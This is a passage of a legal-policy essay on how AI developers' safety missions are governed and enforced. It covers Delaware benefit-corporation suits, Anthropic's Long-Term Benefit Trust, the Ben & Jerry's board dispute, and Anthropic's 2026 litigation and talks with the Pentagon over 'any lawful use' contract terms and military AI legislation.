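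Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares, individually or together. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

The exception greatly lowers the threshold for shareholders of listed AI developers. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to a press estimate cited by Vonk in *Anthropic goes public* (2026). At that price a plaintiff needs about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of the company would cost about $30 billion. Shareholders in a private company must hold the full 2%, which for OpenAI would have been worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

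Neither a person harmed by a model nor a group that claims to speak for humanity can sue over the balancing duty. A wealthy advocacy group could buy enough shares in a listed developer to sue, but it would normally have to own some shares before the developer made the decision it wanted to challenge.

A benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress toward its mission. Its charter or bylaws can require it to report more often, publish the report or use an outside standard, but the Delaware Code does not. Anthropic now reports annually. Its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company owes the public "an honest accounting", but Anthropic chose the measures of success itself. A shareholder could use such a report in court to show what the directors knew, though a bad result would not prove that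 they had failed to balance the interests.

The law protects directors well. In a recent case, shareholders of a benefit corporation complained that a special committee of its board had not searched hard enough for a better offer. They conceded that the committee's members were independent and disinterested, and they did not challenge how it had balanced their interests against others. The court dismissed their claims, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. An AI developer's board could cite this ruling if it accepted a lower bid from a safer buyer, though a judge might look more closely if shareholders challenged the balancing.

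Shareholders who want to drop a company's mission have an easier route than a lawsuit. Since 2020, a Delaware benefit corporation has been able to give up that status with the board's approval and an ordinary majority vote of shareholders, unless its charter requires more. Musk's xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Benefit corporation status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but gives them little reason to do so if investors can replace them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the Trust as the company's answer to this problem. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove part of the board but carries no right to profits.

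The Trust initially chose one of five directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported in October that the Trust now decides who fills four of the seven seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes the rest of the arrangement. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their successors after consulting the company. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

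The Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries. Someone must therefore have the right to sue if they neglect that purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust's founding agreement gave this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company for long enough. Users, employees without enough stock and the general public did not get it. The lawyers set up the Trust under a Delaware statute for noncharitable trusts, so the state's attorney general probably lacks the power over it that she has over OpenAI's nonprofit.

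This makes a lawsuit against the trustees unlikely. If the trustees failed to remove directors who ignored safety, Anthropic could sue, but those directors would control it. Large stockholders could also sue, but many of them would have profited from the decisions in question. The Trust matters mainly because, if the directors elected by the trustees abandon the mission, the trustees can replace them without going to court, where a judge would defer to the board.

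Stockholders can also overrule the Trust. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried called this a "kill switch" and told Fortune it would keep the trustees from going too far (Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026)).

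Anthropic's public listing seems to have put that switch mainly in the hands of insiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explained that a company owned by its seven co-founders would get a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Employees get another class of shares that can vote only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. If so, outside investors cannot easily force Anthropic to drop a safety commitment, or to keep one that the founders and employees want to drop.

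### A shareholder sues over a refused contract

Suppose a listed benefit corporation has the same mission as Anthropic, and the government offers it $200 million over two years to supply AI for choosing military targets. The company's safety team reports that the model makes dangerous mistakes, and its finance team estimates the profit lost by refusing. After two meetings, the directors vote 5–2 to refuse. An investment fund with $3 million of shares sues, arguing that the directors gave away the stockholders' money.

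The fund has enough shares to sue over the balancing duty. But the company lost the money, so the claim belongs to the company, and the fund would be suing on its behalf in a derivative suit. The fund must first ask the board to bring the case, unless at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they had a personal interest in the decision or faced a serious risk of liability. Directors who gained nothing by refusing the contract would probably count as impartial, and the case could end at that stage.

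If the suit went further, the judge would ask whether the directors were informed and disinterested. They had heard from both teams and had no stake in a competitor. The fund would then have to show that no sensible person would have refused the contract, which is almost impossible when the safety team has warned about fatal errors. The contract's size would not help the fund much either. Spread over two years, it is worth $25 million a quarter. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so a company of that size would be giving up about 0.15%.

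Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to find a remedy. Delaware companies can protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do. The judge cannot make the government offer the contract again, and would be reluctant to order a company to build weapons systems.

The fund would probably lose against an ordinary company as well, because the directors could say that a fatal error would ruin the company's reputation. The directors would be more likely to lose if they had announced that the stockholders' returns did not matter, as Newmark and Buckmaster more or less did. The fund's chances would improve greatly if a majority of the directors owned shares in the rival that got the contract instead, and would also improve if the board had refused without looking at the offer. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for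 approving a sale of their company after a two-hour meeting in which they saw none of the documents.

### A shareholder sues over an accepted contract

Now suppose the directors read the same reports and vote 5–2 to accept. A pension fund with $3 million of shares says that an AI system known to make fatal mistakes cannot count as responsible development for the benefit of humanity.

Many people would agree with the pension fund, but it has to meet the same legal test. The directors can say that the contract will pay for safety research, that their engineers will reduce the errors, and that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the work. A judge might find these reasons self-serving but could not easily say that no sensible person would accept them. The directors' own shares would rise in value if the company made more money, but Delaware law does not treat this as a conflict of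 interest.

The pension fund has the advantage that a judge could order the company not to perform the contract. But it may have trouble finding a lawyer, because lawyers in derivative suits usually take their fee from the money they recover for the company, and a profitable contract leaves no loss to recover. The civilians at risk from the system's mistakes have the best reason to sue, but they have no right to enforce the balancing duty.

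The result could be different if the charter prohibited the company from ever supplying AI for choosing targets. Directors have no discretion to ignore a clear prohibition, so the judge would only have to compare the contract with the charter. OpenAI's charter rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters is an intermediate case, because it removes their freedom to balance safety against profit. The shareholder would still need evidence of what they had considered.

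At Anthropic, the Trust could replace any directors it had elected who voted for the contract. Since it elects four of the seven directors, that would be enough to change the majority. It would not have to prove a breach of duty, and it could act much faster than a court. But it might still act too late to stop the contract, and the trustees would have to be willing to use their power against management.

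This suggests that a mission written as a broad purpose mostly protects directors from shareholders who want more profit, and does much less for shareholders who want more safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Delaware law lets the directors decide how much of that cost the company should bear.

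### When directors ignore a danger

Shareholders have a better claim when directors never made a decision about safety. Under a line of cases beginning with *In re Caremark* (1996), directors act in bad faith if they make no effort to monitor a company's most serious legal and safety risks, or knowingly ignore signs of trouble. A company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for bad faith.

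In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Two years later, a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The Boeing directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

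A developer's shareholders could bring this kind of claim if a model caused a disaster and the board had received no reports on its dangers. The protection for balancing decisions would probably not apply if the directors never considered the risk, because they would not have weighed it against other interests. California's SB 53 makes such a claim easier, since it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and directors may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit. But the claim usually comes after the harm, and a board whose safety committee met regularly would have a good defence even if the committee made a bad decision.

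Two shareholder suits involving AI do not require a judge to decide how a board should weigh safety against profit. The Tesla investors who sued over its robotaxis want compensation for a fall in the share price, not a change in how the directors manage safety. In 2024, other Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware for founding xAI, accusing him of diverting talent and resources from Tesla.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

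Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, tried to protect its mission by contract. When Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created a board with a majority of independent directors, who would choose their own successors. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations.

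The arrangement held for about two decades. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In June 2022 Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's board by permanently selling the Israeli rights to Zinger.

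Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in federal court in Manhattan on 5 July, relying on the board's authority under the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). It asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Zinger from selling new products under the brand. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company feared that customers would think it approved of the sales. Carter considered this too speculative, partly because Zinger would use the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names but not the English one. He did not decide whether Unilever had broken the merger agreement.

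The two sides settled in December 2022 and Zinger kept his rights. The terms were confidential, but Ben & Jerry's described some of them when it sued again on 13 November 2024. It said Unilever had promised to respect the board's authority over the social mission and to pay $5 million for donations to human rights groups. According to the new complaint, Unilever then blocked statements supporting a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied breaking its promises. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's added that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, over its political activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest that September.

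Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. A new nine-year limit on directors' terms, applied retroactively, removed Ben & Jerry's independent chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum said that directors had become "ineligible" and that the merger agreement allowed its actions (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)). Mittal later filed a separate defamation suit against Unilever.

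The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said the parent company had also stopped the funding it owed the charity under the agreement, and in March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit (McQuiston's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (2026)). In an expanded complaint in May, the independent board accused Unilever of a "coordinated effort" to take away the board's powers (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

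Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the case on 21 August 2026. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)). He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The disputes over payments and board governance can continue, mainly against Magnum. After four years and two lawsuits, no court had decided whether Unilever violated the board's authority over the social mission.

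### Safety boards that depend on a contract

The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a board can have authority under a contract but no effective way to enforce it. The independent directors were supposed to restrain the owner, but Castel ruled that they could not sue in the company's name. An AI company's safety committee could have the same problem if its powers came from a contract between a parent company and a subsidiary that the parent controlled.

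OpenAI's arrangement is safer in one respect, because the nonprofit and California's attorney general can both sue over the Safety and Security Committee's powers. But if both refused to sue, the committee itself might not be able to. Anthropic's Trust relies less on contracts because its main power comes from its shares.

The sale to Zinger exposed another weakness. Once Zinger owned the right to sell in the West Bank, Unilever did not have to overrule the board's decision about sales there. A developer could similarly license a model to a company not bound by its safety committee. A careful contract would require the committee's consent to any such licence.

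The refused injunction should also worry anyone who relies on a safety committee. If a developer released a model over its committee's objection, the committee would need a court order within days. It could argue that the harm was irreparable because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That argument is stronger than Ben & Jerry's claim of customer confusion, but a judge might still find the danger speculative if experts disagreed about what the model could do.

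In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Idan Reiter draw a different conclusion. They object to "self-appointed" guardians who can override investors and decide how much profit to sacrifice. They think such guardians can hurt investors and also defeat their own mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but Zinger now has permanent rights to sell there. Similarly, Altman returned to OpenAI, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

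The two examples support one part of this argument, that guardians may lose their power if they use it abruptly and without enough support from investors and staff. The evidence on cost is weaker. Gioino reports that Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the months after the 2021 announcement, but its failed bid for a large consumer health business that winter also upset investors. Three companies are too few to show that guardians usually fail, especially since nobody has yet tested Anthropic's Trust in a serious conflict.

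Fried prefers Anthropic's model because investors could remove the trustees, which gives the trustees a reason to compromise. This would make the Trust more likely to survive, but it would also make the trustees more likely to give way when a safety commitment was expensive to keep. A developer that wanted its guardians to hold firm could give them a fixed term, their own budget and an express right to sue in the company's name. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked that right, and a new term limit removed three of them.

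## What was decided outside court: legislation, procurement terms and negotiation

In 2026, the questions of whether the military should use AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance came up in Congress, in the Pentagon's contracts with other developers, and in talks between Anthropic and the government. Neither of Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon required a judge to decide them.

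### A bill to limit designations

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. By the end of July, the bill for fiscal year 2027 included an addition to the supply chain law that would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

The House version of the bill is H.R. 8800 and the Senate version is S. 4784. Such a ban does not appear in the acquisition headings of the House committee's June text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so it may be part of a broader section, or come from the Senate or a later amendment.

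The ban is not yet law. The full House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers were already reconciling it with the Senate version, and they can easily drop a provision that appears in only one of the two. In November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). On 3 December, Congress was still considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

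The effect of the ban would depend on which statute it changed. If it changed only section 3252, it would mostly confirm what Judge Lin had already held, and the Pentagon could still use section 4713. If it also covered section 4713, the argument that won for the government in Washington would fail. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract clause, and the ban would prohibit exclusion for that reason.

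The Pentagon could try to get around the ban by saying it had lost trust in a supplier, not that it was punishing a refusal. A court would then have to decide the real reason, and the two courts have already disagreed on that question. The ban also would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits.

Both versions of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would give the government broad rights to contractors' technical data by default, and a contractor that wanted tighter restrictions would have to justify them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes this change in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the two bills largely as an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which would explain why they help suppliers in one provision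 and burden them in another.

### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth's January memorandum gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A developer that accepts this language cannot prohibit a military use that the law allows.

The Pentagon's main argument for the clause is that military officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, while a software company answers to its owners. Commanders also cannot be expected to check several suppliers' usage policies during an operation.

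Existing law leaves large gaps. No federal statute generally bans lethal autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Government agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a detailed record of a person's life. Under the clause, a developer would have to accept such uses until Congress or a court prohibited them.

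In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a similar clause for its own contracts. It would have licensed agencies to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have extended the dispute to civilian agencies, where the Pentagon's argument about commanders in the middle of an operation does not apply.

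A presidential memorandum in June addressed the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might interfere with a model already in use. It barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). This addresses the fear more directly than excluding one company, because it applies to every supplier. However, a developer that discovers a prohibited use can complain or sue but cannot switch the model off without approval.

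### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term on 2 March barring the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

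The term on weapons adds little to "any lawful use" because it applies only where existing rules already require human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. This protection is useful if the full contract works that way, but OpenAI published only excerpts. The surveillance term is stronger because it covers some data that the government can legally buy, though the word "intentionally" could allow much incidental monitoring.

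OpenAI also kept some technical control. It would run the models in the cloud, use its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. Although the Pentagon trusts OpenAI, this is awkward to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, since the majority treated Anthropic's similar control over Claude's refusals as a supply chain risk.

Other developers accepted the Pentagon's basic demand. In February xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a group that also included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

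These agreements greatly weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Constantin reported that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Most of the move therefore happened before the D.C. Circuit had decided whether the designation was legal.

Developers negotiating with the Pentagon now also have to consider that ruling. The trade association CCIA thinks it turned a law against foreign espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". The new agreements may therefore reflect what developers were afraid to refuse as well as what they thought was safe. But they don't prove coercion, because some companies may agree with the Pentagon that elected governments should decide how to fight wars.

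### Talks with Anthropic

Anthropic kept negotiating with the government while suing it. In April it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to selected organisations. Amodei discussed the model with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 17 April. A few days later, Trump said that a deal to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models was "possible".

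Mythos allowed the two sides to cooperate on cybersecurity without settling their argument about weapons and surveillance. The government wanted to find flaws in its networks before an attacker did, and neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions applied to that work.

No agreement on the Pentagon's contract clause appears to have followed the April meeting. Despite the talks, the government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, Constantin wrote.

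The talks also became an issue in the San Francisco case. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether national security agencies had expanded their use of Claude, including Mythos. She thought it would be inconsistent to give more sensitive work to a company they considered untrustworthy. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, objected on national security grounds and asked for a week if she still wanted the information. Lin later counted the White House's discussions about Mythos against the government. Her reasoning is sensible, but it could make officials reluctant to negotiate with a company that is suing them.

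### What the lawsuits added

One argument for courts is that judges have to explain their decisions. In *Against Settlement* (1984), the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that a judge's job is to interpret and apply public values, not just to end a quarrel between two parties. When the parties settle privately, others may not learn what the law requires. The two courts' opinions support Fiss's argument, because other developers can read why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other. They can learn much less from the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Google, which are mostly secret.

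Lawsuits can also make evidence public. The San Francisco case released the emails in which Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, discussed contract terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that the emails showed a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, not over the Pentagon's access to it. Before the case, the public had relied largely on each side's statements. Even after Lin's August ruling, the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* that firsthand accounts were scarce. The government's answer to Lin about Mythos shows that courts can only partly solve this problem.

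The most widely supported argument in Anthropic's cases was that courts protect a weaker party from the state. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen friend-of-court briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In one of the fifteen, 149 former judges argued that Anthropic wanted only to avoid punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and that nobody was trying to force the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

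The San Francisco injunction stopped a government-wide ban within weeks, faster than the company could have negotiated an end to it. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon, which showed that courts protect a company from the state only if judges are willing to question the state's reasons.

### The objections to using courts

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in February that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. He objected to a defence secretary and a chief executive settling such important questions through private bargaining, without democratic input or lasting rules. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. The two positions are compatible, since a court can stop an illegal punishment even if it is the wrong place to write a policy on autonomous weapons.

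Employees of OpenAI and Google who supported Anthropic in court argued that until there is suitable legislation, developers' contractual and technical limits are an important safeguard against misuse. This partly answers people who would leave the matter to Congress. On this view, a court that protects a developer from retaliation keeps those limits available in the meantime, without having to decide whether each one is wise. The weakness is that the court would protect foolish limits as well as sensible ones.

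Another objection is that judges know too little about the technology. In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), the political scientist Donald Horowitz argued that judges learn a lot about the parties in front of them but less about the wider problem, and that those parties may not be typical. A judge who sets a rule for autonomous weapons after hearing evidence about Claude might misjudge a very different system.

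The legal scholar Abram Chayes was more optimistic in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He thought judges could handle complicated public disputes by using experts and hearing from a wide range of people. Lin's case gives Chayes some support, because the evidence corrected the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable a model already in use. Judges had more trouble predicting how Anthropic might train future models, which depends on people as well as technology. The D.C. Circuit was also less able to investigate this question itself, because it was reviewing the Pentagon's decision instead of holding a trial.

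Congress moved more slowly than the courts in this dispute. Lin reached a final ruling in less than six months, and the D.C. Circuit took about six and a half. Lawmakers introduced the House defence bill in May and still had not agreed on a final text in early December. Procurement was faster than either. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours and replaced most of its classified use of Claude by September. A more serious problem with litigation than slowness is that a ruling can change on appeal, so the dispute may remain unsettled for years.

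Horowitz also pointed out that courts depend on somebody bringing a case. Anthropic had the money to sue and billions of dollars at stake, but the people most affected by military AI may have no realistic way to sue. In 2026 an American strike killed about 120 children at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. US officials quoted in press reports partly blamed over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American law makes it very difficult for foreign families to sue over wartime strikes. The House defence bill would require a report on the investigation into civilian harm at the school, according to the contents published by Bill Sponsor. Congress can demand such a report without anyone having to bring a lawsuit.

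### Deciding which military uses to allow

Only legislation can decide for every developer and every future defence secretary whether a military use of AI is acceptable. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the use of AI to kill without human authorisation or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill takes a broader approach. According to the committee's summary, it would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements and a list of prohibited uses. A defence secretary could then not remove those protections by rewriting a directive.

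Suppose the Pentagon wants AI to shoot down incoming missiles when there is no time for a person to approve each shot. Congress could allow this while prohibiting drones from choosing which people to kill. A contract could set a maximum error rate and require new tests whenever the developer updates the model. If the Pentagon needed the system for an unexpected use, it could negotiate a temporary exception with the developer. The judges in Anthropic's cases could not make any of these choices, because they were deciding only whether the government had treated the company lawfully.

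Contracts are useful for technical details but are a weak basis for a general rule. Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous warfare did not stop the Pentagon from looking for another supplier. Negotiation can be quicker and more flexible, but its results depend on what each side needs from the other, and the public may never learn the terms. Congress has more democratic authority, but it can write vague rules or allow uses that many AI researchers consider unsafe.

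Even a clear statute could be hard to enforce in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government was intercepting their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was certainly impending. Someone who suspects that the military is using AI to monitor them could face the same problem. Congress could partly address this problem by giving an inspector access to classified records and requiring regular reports. The central repository for AI incidents proposed in the Senate bill would help such an inspector only if the military reported its own mistakes.
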